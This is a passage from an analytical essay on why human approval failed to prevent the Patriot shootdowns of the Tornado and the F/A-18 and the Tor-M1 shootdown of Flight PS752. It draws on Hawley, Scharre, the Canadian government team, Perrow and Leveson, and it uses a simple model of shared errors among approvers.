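After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow a second look at targets. This gave less protection against a false ballistic missile track than against a false anti-radiation missile track. Scharre explains that firing at an anti-radiation missile now took two human actions, because someone had to take the launcher off standby and someone had to approve the target. Batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave much less time to react and which nobody had reason to think the system would confuse with aircraft. For those tracks, standby was the only barrier before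 launch.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, covered in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command center, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for that battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

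The tactical director, who controlled the battalion's engagements from the command center, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted the launchers prepared in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer was already displaying one. Once a launcher became available, the system fired two missiles without further human action.

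Central Command gave a different version, in which the command center "ordered that two missiles be launched", according to The Washington Post. If that is literally true, an officer deliberately fired at a missile that was not there, as in the Tornado shootdown. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is more likely because his team read the inquiry documents, he later discussed the findings with the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and he explains how the order produced the launch. Scharre gives the same sequence. Central Command may have been describing the order by its result, and Hawley says that it was "tantamount to an order to engage". But the two accounts conflict, and the published summary does not settle the matter. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but the summary did not specify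 them.

According to Hawley, nobody authorized an attack on White's aircraft or on anything else. The tactical director thought he still had to decide whether to fire.

### The missile that was not there

Central Command said that the crews had mistaken White's jet for a missile, but it did not explain how. Hawley described the case the same way in 2007. By 2017 he was instead saying that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no real object. Scharre also thinks this likely, and adds that the Patriot was displaying White's F/A-18 separately and correctly as an aircraft. Its IFF was working.

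The Patriot batteries had lined up along the road to Baghdad instead of spreading out over an area as usual, so their radars may have overlapped. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its own signal takes to return, so if it picks up a neighboring battery's signal, it can show an object where there is none. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of the Patriot, proposed a similar mechanism in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005).

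The interference theory explains why a working IFF failed to protect White. His transponder could identify his own track as friendly, but it had no effect on a different track that the Patriot had labeled a missile. The theory may also explain why the reports from two batteries agreed. If their radars were interfering with each other, both reports came from the same fault, and the command center would have wrongly treated the second as independent confirmation.

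The Tornado had been hit by a PAC-2, an older interceptor that explodes near its target. The two missiles fired at the false track on 2 April were PAC-3s, which have to strike the target directly and use their own radar seekers to find it at the end of the flight. They flew to where the ground radar had placed the ballistic missile and began searching. There was no ballistic missile, but White's jet was nearby and they homed in on it. White saw them coming, called out a warning over the radio and tried to evade them, but both hit the jet.

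Hawley thinks White was in the wrong place at the wrong time. Postol suspects a second fault, because the seekers should have searched only a limited area and the interceptors made large course corrections to reach the aircraft. Postol was outside the classified investigation, but his objection is reasonable. If an interceptor will accept any object it finds near the predicted point, a false track endangers every aircraft in the area.

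The operators could still have stopped the interceptors, since a Patriot crew can abort them in flight. An Army board later decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered that judgment hindsight. The two batteries and the command center all believed that a ballistic missile was incoming. An officer who had not meant to fire yet would probably have thought the launch premature, which is a poor reason to destroy the interceptors.

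### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises before the war. The board was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had also shown that the Patriot misclassified tracks. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but its testers never checked whether they could. The software's developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

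The Army relied on operators to catch the software's mistakes but left them unaware of which mistakes to look for, which is probably the most damaging finding about human authorization in either case.

It applies more directly to the Tornado. According to Scharre, the tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, so the Army could have warned the lieutenant about this error. The false ballistic missile track was a new problem, so nobody could have trained the tactical director to expect it, but the Army could have made sure he understood what his order would do.

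The crews also needed some sense of how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. As a hypothetical example, if the software had recognized every real missile and mistaken an aircraft for one on only one flight in 4,500, it would have produced about nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. A missile symbol on an operator's screen would then have been equally likely to be an aircraft or a missile, even though the software was right about more than 99.9% of flights.

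A crew might still choose to fire at those odds, because a missed ballistic missile could kill many people. But a crew that knew the odds would have good reason to use any time it had to check for signs of a mistake.

Few batteries had the connections to do this well. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks between systems did not exist, although military planners tended to assume that Patriots, radar planes and Aegis ships routinely shared what they saw. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and the battery that shot down the Tornado barely had that connection.

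Training did not prepare crews to question the system either. The Army's board of inquiry criticized a "blind faith in technology" and an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgment. The Army certified crews as ready for combat once they had practiced set procedures enough to perform them reliably. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at batteries and battalion command centers.

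Hawley traces much of this to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army was so pleased with the Patriot that it cut training and used less experienced crews. He had written a paper in 1992 warning about overreliance on automation in air defense, so he had an interest in showing that he had been right. But the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

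### Was the Patriot in effect fully automated?

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This implies that the system would fire on the same targets with or without the crew, so human authorization would provide no protection. Hawley was more cautious in an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), writing that poor training and extensive automation "can" have this result.

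U.S. Patriot crews made nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, in addition to the two fratricides. These successes do not help to test the claim, because agreeing with the machine was the right decision each time, and a crew that approved everything would have produced the same record as a careful one.

The Tornado shootdown gives the claim some support. A person had to approve the shot, and the lieutenant approved firing at what the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The RAF board found that training had focused on recognizing generic threats, with too little on the specific threat from Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Better training might have taught her that a descending jet could look like an anti-radiation missile, and that the other units' failure to see the supposed missile was a warning sign.

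However, she tried to check the computer rather than simply handing it the decision. She failed largely because she lacked information. The Tornado's transponder was dead, her battery had no Mode I codes, and she could not see the wider air picture. The RAF board listed doctrine and training as one of eight contributory factors. A much better crew in the same position might also have fired.

In *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley writes that effective control requires a crew to have access to adequate information about the situation and the expertise to understand what it means. The lieutenant certainly lacked that information, and training could not have supplied it.

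The F/A-18 shootdown is better evidence for Hawley's claim. If his account of the order is right, the system fired without anyone deciding that it should. To avoid an accidental launch, the tactical director needed to know, and to remember under pressure, that his batteries were in automatic mode and that only standby was keeping them from firing. He did not need a better radar picture for that.

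Even in this case, the batteries were in automatic mode because commanders had deliberately left them that way for ballistic missiles, not because of poor training. The commanders had required a human check before an automatic launch, and the director's misunderstanding removed it. Hawley later called standby a poor way of preventing automatic launches, so the arrangement itself deserves some of the blame.

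The word "inadequately" is also unclear. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for people supervising such a system, because humans are so bad at staying alert for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. If no realistic training would be enough, his claim applies to every crew that supervises a highly automated weapon, and better training will not solve the problem.

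Better instruction might not have saved White either. A tactical director who fully understood his settings could have kept the launchers on standby while he considered the track. But two batteries were reporting a ballistic missile, one of them believed it was the missile's target, and he had only moments to decide. He might well have given the same order, intending to fire.

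## Why did the rule requiring approval not protect Flight PS752?

The approval rule did not protect Flight PS752 because the Tor-M1 operator fired without the required approval. By Iran's account, he waited about 20 seconds for an answer from the coordination center, then decided on his own to fire.

Almost everything known about what happened inside the vehicle comes from Iran, the state responsible for the shootdown. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran published an interim report in July 2020 and a final one in March 2021. A Canadian government team then compared Iran's account with videos, flight data and classified intelligence. It found no reason to doubt the times Iran gave, but it thought Iran had left out most of what its military did.

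### An open airport under a missile alert

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran had also moved mobile missile units into positions around Tehran to meet an American counterstrike, which never came. One unit, a Tor-M1, had reached Bidkaneh, west of the capital, around midnight. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, later said that the air defense network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit.

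Airliners kept flying after Iran's military had assessed the risk that its own forces would misidentify one. It rated that risk "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four airways in western Iran and "low" for departures from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport. Iran reasoned that controllers would not have time to redirect flights near the border if the Americans attacked. The Government of Canada team found this unconvincing because nobody could predict where or when a counterstrike would come. Iran had also placed missile units under the airport's flight paths, which suggests it expected an attack there.

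Controllers kept sending traffic through even the western airways until about 5:15 a.m., three hours after the missile launches, and Iran published no notice about those airways until after 9 a.m. It issued no warning about flights from Tehran. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration barred American carriers from Iranian airspace at 3:40 a.m., citing a risk of "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine International Airlines was not on the agency's distribution list.

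Iranian officials defended the decision to keep flying by citing their experience managing airspace during the 1980s war with Iraq. Javad Zarif, then the foreign minister, told Der Spiegel that the decision had been both technical and political. After the shootdown, Iran's military reassessed the risk with the errors that had led to it included, and still concluded that PS752 had been safe to fly.

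From about 4 a.m., the military took the precaution of clearing each flight leaving Tehran before its pilots could start their engines. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran wrote that this would help the defense network identify civilian flights correctly and avoid shooting at them. PS752 was late because the airline had to unload baggage to bring the aircraft under its weight limit. At 5:51, its pilots asked to start their engines. Air traffic control passed the request to the military, and the pilots had clearance within four minutes. They took off at 6:12.

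The precaution could work only if the information reached the people operating the missiles. Iran maintained that its military had PS752's flight details and the civilian radar data, but the Government of Canada team found no evidence that anyone passed these to the Tor-M1 crew or their immediate commanders.

### How a departing airliner seemed to come from Iraq

A Tor-M1 must be aligned to north before it can show its operator the true direction of a target. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, someone failed to follow the alignment procedure after the unit moved, so every direction on the operator's display was 107 degrees too high. The final report put the error at 105 degrees.

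The Iranian reports give directions in degrees clockwise from north, so east is 90, south 180 and west 270. When the operator detected PS752 at 6:13:56, the aircraft was roughly southeast of his vehicle, at 143 degrees. Adding 107 gives 250, or west-southwest. The aircraft was flying roughly northwest, on a course of 309 degrees. Adding 107 gives 416, and subtracting a full circle of 360 leaves 56, or roughly northeast.

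| | True | With a 107° error | With a 105° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the aircraft from the unit | 143° | 250° | 248° |
| Course of the aircraft | 309° | 56° | 54° |
| Angle between its course and a straight line to the unit | 14° | 14° | 14° |

Binnie pointed out in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the interim report gives the false course as 52 degrees in its text but 56 on its map. The arithmetic supports 56. The two Iranian figures for the misalignment differ by only two degrees, which hardly matters.

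The operator was right that PS752 was getting closer to his vehicle, as the last row of the table shows. Its course was only 14 degrees away from pointing straight at the vehicle, and rotating the whole picture does not change how directly an aircraft is heading for the viewer. But he was wrong about where it had come from, because the rotation made an airliner leaving Tehran's airport look like something flying toward Tehran from the direction of Iraq, where the American forces were.

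The same error would have disguised a real attack, because a cruise missile approaching from 250 degrees would have appeared at 357 degrees, almost due north.

However, a misalignment does not change a target's speed or height. PS752 was climbing normally after takeoff, which was evidence against an attack, as Iran Air 655's climb had been. Missile experts told the Government of Canada team that the misalignment should not have affected how the operator saw the climb. The team did not know how precisely this Tor-M1 displayed height, so it is less clear how easily he could have seen it.

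The operator may have had other ways to check the target's identity. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian military IFF equipment may use a different frequency band from civilian transponders, and the Canadian team could not determine whether this unit had working IFF. Tor-M1s are known to carry a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Some armed forces with older missile systems mark civilian air routes on the radar display by hand and confirm them with their commanders. Iran has not explained which of these checks, if any, the operator could have made or did make.

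Iran's investigators blamed the misalignment and, as a separate error, the operator's classification of the track. They wrote that he would not have fired if he had recognized it as a passenger aircraft.

### The message that did not arrive

According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, the operator tried to report the track to the coordination center about 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. He classified the track as a threat and fired at 6:14:41, about 45 seconds after detecting it. The investigators gave all these times a margin of error of three seconds, and the final report puts some of the events two seconds earlier.

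In Iran's version, nobody heard the operator when he tried to notify his command, and the center's recordings do not contain his message. The Government of Canada team could not confirm that he had tried to send one. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) described him as notifying his command, which "never responded". That wording could suggest that someone heard him and failed to answer.

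Hajizadeh suggested that the network might have been jammed or clogged with traffic. Iran's military prosecutor found no solid evidence of a cyberattack or other interference, and the Canadian team found no sign of jamming. The team considered overload more likely, either because the network could not carry all the messages or because the officers receiving them could not keep up. But an overloaded network should have cut off other Tor-M1 operators too, and Iran has not reported that this happened.

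The rule still applied when an operator could not reach the center, and Iran's investigators described it as an added safeguard against error. The Canadian team thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual because of the alert, but still considered it very unlikely that a single operator could launch without his command's approval.

Iran's investigators do not say why the operator broke the rule. Fear is a plausible reason. Attackers usually try to destroy systems like the Tor-M1 first, so he may have thought a missile was heading for him and his crew. Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. That seems inconsistent with the 20 seconds between the operator's report and the launch, unless Hajizadeh was counting only the time left after the operator stopped waiting for an answer.

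Even with a working link, the center could have missed the mistake. The operator would have reported a target west-southwest of him and heading northeast. An officer who looked only at that part of the map would have found no airliner, and might have taken this to confirm that the track was hostile. To discover the mistake, the officer would have had to notice PS752 at the same distance in another direction, or notice that the operator was not reporting an airliner where there was one. But the Government of Canada team thought that a normal exchange of target directions between the unit and its command would probably have exposed the mismatch.

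### The second missile

The first missile's warhead exploded near the aircraft about 18 seconds after launch. The Tor-M1's radar stayed locked on. The operator saw the track continuing and fired again at 6:15:11, 30 seconds after his first shot. Security camera footage published by The New York Times supports Iran's account of two launches.

Air defense crews commonly fire two missiles in succession before checking the result. According to the Government of Canada team, this operator fired one, checked the result, and then fired another. So he made two separate decisions to shoot, and by the second decision he had gone about 50 seconds without an answer from the center. The interim report mentions no further attempt to call.

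The pause gave him time to reconsider, but he seems to have used it to check whether he had hit the target. Seeing the track keep flying gave him no new information about what it was, and for someone convinced that he was shooting at a cruise missile, it was a reason to shoot again.

The Tor-M1 steers its missiles by radio. Experts told the Canadian team that after the second launch, the operator could probably still have prevented a hit by cutting off the guidance at any point before the missile arrived. The last recorded contact between the system and the second missile came 13 seconds after launch, and there is no evidence that he tried to stop the missile.

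Holding back the second missile might not have saved anyone. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran thought the first missile had most probably done the damage, since the aircraft's transponder signals stopped when that missile exploded. The Canadian team judged from the videos that the second missile also detonated, but could not tell how much damage it did. The aircraft caught fire and crashed at 6:18:23.

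### Nine earlier flights

Nine other airliners had left Imam Khomeini airport that morning, eight of them after Iran attacked the bases in Iraq. The Government of Canada team argued that these flights should have exposed the misalignment, because they too would have appeared to come from the southwest. If the operator had reported them, as he was required to, his superiors would have realized that he was seeing airliners in the wrong place and could have corrected the error or taken him off duty.

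The number of flights the operator could have seen in the wrong place depends on when the misalignment began. If it began when the unit arrived around midnight, he could have seen all nine. But Iran's final report attributed it to a 100-meter move at 4:54 a.m., and only four airliners took off between then and PS752. Iran also claimed that the unit was on standby from the move until 6:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. If its radar was off during that time, as standby may imply, PS752 was the first departing airliner the operator could have seen on the misaligned display, and nobody would have had an earlier chance to catch the mistake.

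The Canadian team doubted both claims. A Tor-M1 moving such a short distance would probably move under its own power and would not normally need realigning afterward. It is more likely to lose its alignment if the crew switches it off to carry it on a trailer, but the team found no confirmation that this had happened. Hajizadeh said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire" that night, so it makes little sense that a missile unit would be left inactive for more than an hour.

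These are good reasons to distrust Iran's timeline. The team also concluded that the operator and his superiors had "very likely" been in contact several times about earlier flights, but the evidence for this is weaker. The team assumed he followed the reporting procedure for those flights and published no record of any such contact. If the unit was tracking airliners all morning, it is also unclear why he fired at this one. He may have recognized the others, or his superiors may have identified them for him. The unit's recorders might settle this, but Iran has not given outsiders access to them.

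The Canadian team concluded that Iran tracked several targets that morning without being able to tell passenger aircraft from threats. If so, the operator's mistake was one result of a wider failure to identify aircraft.

### Was the operator really alone?

A Tor-M1 usually has a crew of three or four, including a vehicle commander. Iran's account focuses on one man and omits what the others did while he classified the track, waited for an answer and fired twice. The Government of Canada team had unconfirmed information that he might have been an instructor on the system. If so, inexperience would be a poor explanation for his errors.

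Iran has not clarified where the vehicle fitted into its air defenses either. Tor-M1s often work in a battery, in which a command post oversees several vehicles. They can also work alone, and Janes reported that satellite imagery appeared to show an Iranian vehicle doing so near Asaluyeh in October 2019. The Canadian team could not establish which arrangement applied near Tehran. It also could not determine whether the "coordination center" that the operator tried to call was a battery command post or something higher up, or how it was connected to the civil-military center that handled takeoff clearances.

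If one overloaded channel was the operator's only link to anyone with a wider view, his commanders' approval rule required him to hold fire whenever that channel failed, even though they had told him to expect cruise missiles that night. If he had a command post nearby, its officers should have noticed that his display was off by more than 90 degrees. The Canadian team blamed his immediate superiors in either case, and criticized Iran for not explaining whether he had any backup means of communication.

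None of this excuses the launch. But it does undermine Hajizadeh's claim that the disaster happened "because of the hasty decision of one person".

### The dispute over intent

Iranian officials at first blamed an engine fire, and an armed forces spokesman called reports of a missile "psychological warfare". After three days of denials, Iran admitted that its forces had shot down the airliner, and it has attributed the shootdown to human error ever since.

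People on both sides of the dispute call the shot deliberate, but they mean different things by the word. The Government of Canada team used it because the operator meant to fire and to destroy his target. The team thought he probably did not know the target was an airliner, and found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the attack.

Many of the victims' relatives do not accept that the shootdown was a mistake. Some believe Iran shot the aircraft down on purpose, or that it kept the airspace open so airliners would shield the country from an American attack. In its own investigation, their association also accused Iran's accident investigators of breaching international regulations (PS752 Justice, 2023).

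The relatives have reason to be suspicious. Iran denied the shootdown for three days, and bulldozers were clearing the crash site within hours, before foreign investigators could examine the wreckage. In a recording obtained by CBC News, a man identified by the broadcaster's sources as Zarif suggested that the shootdown was an accident but also raised the possibility that "infiltrators" had acted on purpose. The Canadian team took this as speculation.

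The team investigated and rejected some of the more specific suspicions. It found no sign that anyone had removed passengers from the flight in advance. One relative had noticed that a flight-tracking website showed an earlier Atlas Global airliner zigzagging, as though to avoid military sites. The team attributed this to a software or transponder fault, because an airliner cannot make the right-angle turns shown on the website.

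A conversation between the control tower and another pilot is also evidence against a plan that included the civilian authorities. The pilot of an Aseman Airlines jet flying toward Tehran saw the missiles and told the tower. The controller seemed surprised, asked for more details and tried with growing alarm to reach PS752. This does not rule out a secret order within the military, but it shows that civilian authorities had an eyewitness report of missiles from the start, which makes their later denials harder to excuse.

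Canada's finding deserves more weight than Iran's denial of intent. The dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents, and the Canadian government was preparing to demand reparations, so it had a strong reason to publish any evidence of a planned attack. But Canada's team had no access to the operator or his equipment, and outsiders cannot check the classified intelligence it used. Misidentification is the best-supported explanation, though the evidence does not exclude an intentional attack.

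### How far Iran's account can be trusted

Iran's investigators wrote in the interim report that they had worked independently and had access to the people and records they needed. But the investigation board was part of the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, which answers to a government ministry. In the final report, the board treated the military's conduct as outside its scope and relied heavily on the military's account. A senior Ukrainian official, quoted anonymously in SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*, called the interim account "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often. Iran rejected the Canadian findings, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*.

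Independent evidence supports some of the account. Videos confirm the two launches, flight data confirm the airliner's route, and photographs of debris match the Tor-M1's missile. The misalignment is less certain, but the Government of Canada team considered it likely and found it consistent with the system's technical specifications. Iran is the only source for the short move, the hour on standby and the failed message.

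Iran is also the only source for the claim that nobody approved the shot, although the Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted it. If a superior did approve the launch and Iran concealed this to protect him, the shootdown would resemble the Vincennes case more closely. On the available evidence, it is more likely that the operator fired without the approval he needed, as Iran said.

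## What would the people approving have needed in order to refuse?

To refuse a wrong shot, a person needs a reason to doubt the target and a chance to act on that doubt. In air defense, that takes five things: information independent of the source of the error, time to use it, knowledge of how the system fails, authority to wait, and a weapon set not to launch unless someone acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes a similar list by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants anyone deciding on lethal force to have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. Asaro's list leaves out the weapon's settings, which mattered a great deal in the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18.

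The table applies the five conditions to the people whose decisions led to each launch. For Tehran, it also includes the coordination center, whose approval the operator needed.

| | Independent information | Time | Knowledge of how the system fails | Authority to wait | Inaction means no launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers (Iran Air 655) | On the ship, but did not reach him | A few minutes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
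| Lieutenant (Tornado) | Almost none | About a minute | No | Yes | Probably |
| Tactical director (F/A-18) | None | Moments | No | Yes | Only while launchers were on standby |
| Operator (PS752) | Did not reach him | About 45 seconds | Unclear | Yes, and orders to wait | Yes |
| Coordination center (PS752) | Probably | Never asked | Unclear | Yes | By rule only |

Everyone had the authority to wait, so a stronger right to refuse would probably have changed little. But that authority is much easier to use when waiting is safe. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) discusses aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. The Navy can allow this because an aborted landing normally leaves the aircraft safely in the air, whereas a Patriot crew that holds fire is safe only if the track is not a missile.

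Rogers mainly lacked independent information. His ship's computers had the airliner's true height and its Mode III reply, but he depended on a few people to tell him what the data meant. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, argues that the captain had become "an authority rather than an expert", someone who decided whether to fire the missiles but did not interpret the evidence himself. Rochlin had watched crews train on aircraft carriers, where the officer running the fight combines reports from several sources.

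Dotterway gives stress less weight than the Vincennes investigators did, and Rochlin points out that a warship is useless if it can't work in the confusion of battle. Dotterway instead blames a lack of negative feedback, meaning information that would have corrected the crew's mistake. Rogers had more time than anyone else in the table, but he had no particular reason to spend it checking an altitude that his officers were reporting with confidence.

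The lieutenant in Kuwait lacked both information and knowledge of the Patriot's weaknesses. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that it had trained Patriot control officers mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. With better training, the lieutenant still would not have known what the track was, but she might have waited longer.

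To refuse, the tactical director needed to know what his order would do, and he needed the system set to wait for his approval after he gave it. The Army could also have warned him about false missile tracks, which were an old problem. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, signals from radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars had caused trouble for Patriots during the 1991 Gulf War. The television station CBS-11 later reported on an internal Army document about a Patriot battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the 2003 invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and the document concluded that sharing the information more widely could have minimized the problem.

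Near Tehran, the information existed but did not reach the operator. The Tor-M1 could also launch a missile without the coordination center's approval, so the lack of approval prevented a launch only if the operator obeyed the rule requiring it. A lock that only the center could release would have stopped him, but it would also have left his crew unable to defend themselves whenever the link failed, as it apparently did that morning.

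### Why a second approver may add little

Adding another approver provides little separate check if that person relies on the report of the unit asking to fire, as Admiral Less did with the Vincennes.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each approver has a probability *m* of missing an error, and that in a share *c* of cases a shared error misleads everyone. In the remaining cases the approvers make their mistakes independently, so the chance that all *n* of them miss the error is *m* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *m*ⁿ. A wrong target then gets past all of them with probability

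*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

The figures below use *m* = 0.2. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for real crews.

| Approvers | No shared errors (*c* = 0) | Shared errors in 10% of cases (*c* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 28% |
| Two | 4% | 13.6% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.7% |

Each new approver cuts the chance that a wrong target gets through by four-fifths, but only if the approvers share no errors. With shared errors, a third approver hardly helps, and even a hundred could not bring that chance below 10%. Reducing shared errors works better than adding approvers. If a force with two approvers halved *c* to 0.05, a wrong target would get through 8.8% of the time, less often than with three approvers and the original *c*.

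In the model, when *c* is 0.1, shared errors account for about 36% of the wrong targets that pass one approver and 74% of those that pass two. This suggests that most mistakes that get past two people will be shared errors, even if such errors are fairly rare.

These figures overstate how much a second approver helps, because they assume that people stay just as careful when someone else is checking. But Less and Carlson both deferred to the Vincennes. If having a partner made each approver miss 40% of errors instead of 20%, two of them would let a wrong target through 24.4% of the time, barely better than one careful approver.

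Leveson and colleagues describe the same problem in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because each joint had a backup seal, but when the main seal failed, it caused the backup to fail too.

A second approver is more useful with a separate source of information. The Sides had its own sensors, and Rochlin notes that the ship's data confirmed both the airliner's flight path and its civilian transponder code. But separate equipment does not guarantee independence. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile had separate radars, but those may have interfered with each other. A headquarters that wants independent confirmation has to ask how each crew got its information and whether one fault could explain all the reports.

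### The objection from decision time

An air defense officer could fairly object that there is no time for all this when a missile may be moments away. Devitt adds that training can speed up instinctive reactions but not deliberation, so people will fall further behind as weapons get faster.

Holding fire can also get people killed. Rochlin recounts that the crew of the Stark failed to treat an approaching Iraqi aircraft as a possible threat and did not prepare their defenses properly. Each added check gives someone another chance to refuse a shot that the crew should have taken. The model above leaves out this risk because it counts only wrong targets.

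The objection is very strong for ballistic missiles. It is weaker for the other cases, because Rogers had several minutes and a short delay might have saved the Tornado. It also applies mainly to the last minute, and many of the decisions that endangered these aircraft were made hours or years earlier, when nobody was in a hurry.

Iran had about four hours to close the airspace between its missile attack and the takeoff of PS752. Closing it would have protected the airliner despite the misaligned radar, the failed message and an operator who broke the rules. Leveson and colleagues recommend this kind of measure, arguing that removing a hazard is usually cheaper and more effective than adding backups to control it.

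Closing the airspace is not always possible. A government can close its own for a night, but the U.S. Navy could hardly have kept the Gulf's airways empty for as long as its ships were there. In Iraq the coalition's own aircraft had to keep flying, so planners needed to keep them away from the Patriots instead. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, and it might have taken a different route if the procedure had taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Corridors would help less with false tracks, because interference could make a false track appear right beside one.

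Other remedies give the crew better information before a track appears. Less's staff and Iran's military both had information about civilian flights that did not reach the people who needed it. Sending it to them in advance, in a form they could compare with their displays, would have taken no time during the engagement. An alignment check would also have taken no time then. An operator who compared the displayed position of one known airliner with its real position would have noticed the Tor-M1's misalignment.

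Commanders can also choose a cautious default. The US Department of Defense reports that early in the 1991 air war, Patriot batteries fired under automatic computer control and soldiers had no part in the decision. Units later changed to a manual mode in which operators decided. Iraq's ballistic missiles were also a real danger in 1991, so such a threat does not by itself rule out manual control, although a large enough salvo might. Software changes and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars eventually solved the problem with stray signals. In the model's terms, those repairs reduced *c*, which an extra approver could not have done.

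Devitt proposes that commanders authorize a weapon's actions before an engagement rather than during it. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would study the weapon in simulations slowed to human speed, consult experts, and then approve what it may do and under what conditions.

This would give people time to think, but the Patriot's programmers and Iran's risk assessors had time and still made serious mistakes. A commander signing such a directive would need evidence about the actual airspace where the weapon would operate, and would have to withdraw the directive when conditions changed.

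### Are such failures inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave reasons to doubt that any list of remedies could be complete. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, about which he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). His theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled. According to AHRQ, the U.S. government's health care research agency, a process in a tightly coupled system must finish within a certain period once it starts. Perrow also warned that safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity.

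The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well because a safeguard, keeping the launchers on standby, contributed to it. The system was in automatic mode, so an order to make the launchers ready led to a launch.

Hawley calls both Patriot fratricides normal accidents, but the label fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles and the Army had not fixed the fault. The failures around PS752 were also mostly simple, and the Government of Canada team concluded that the shootdown "could and should have been avoided".

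A rival group of researchers, including Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They and later writers in this tradition attributed the low accident rates to habits that any organization could in principle learn, such as looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations and deferring to the people who know the work best. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts were struck by how well the Navy performed even though its crews were young and inexperienced and half of a ship's officers left every year. The lieutenant's inexperience therefore might not have been decisive in a better organization.

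Hawley would like Patriot units to work this way, but wrote in 2017 that they still fell short. An organization that looked for small failures would have told every battery about the false tracks in Jordan.

Leveson and colleagues criticize both theories. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. His opponents studied organizations that already had good safety records, so they could not show that the habits they admired had made those organizations safe. They also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather, whereas in wartime a captain has to weigh safety against the mission.

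This criticism applies especially to air defense, where a crew cannot safely put off its decision. It also weighs against giving front-line operators more freedom. High-reliability researchers argued that operators may need to get around foolish rules in a crisis. Leveson and colleagues reply that ignoring procedures has sometimes prevented accidents but has often caused them, and that the difference is usually clear only afterward. The Tor-M1 operator broke a sensible rule while looking at a display that showed the wrong direction.

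In their view, complexity and tight coupling are largely matters of design. Air traffic control is safe partly because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before anyone gets hurt. Closed airspace and return corridors apply the same idea to air defense. For PS752 and the Tornado, this view is more convincing than calling the accidents inevitable. Design helps less against a ballistic missile, because the attacker decides when to launch it and the defender can't slow it down.

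## Would more automation, or less, have prevented the shootdowns?

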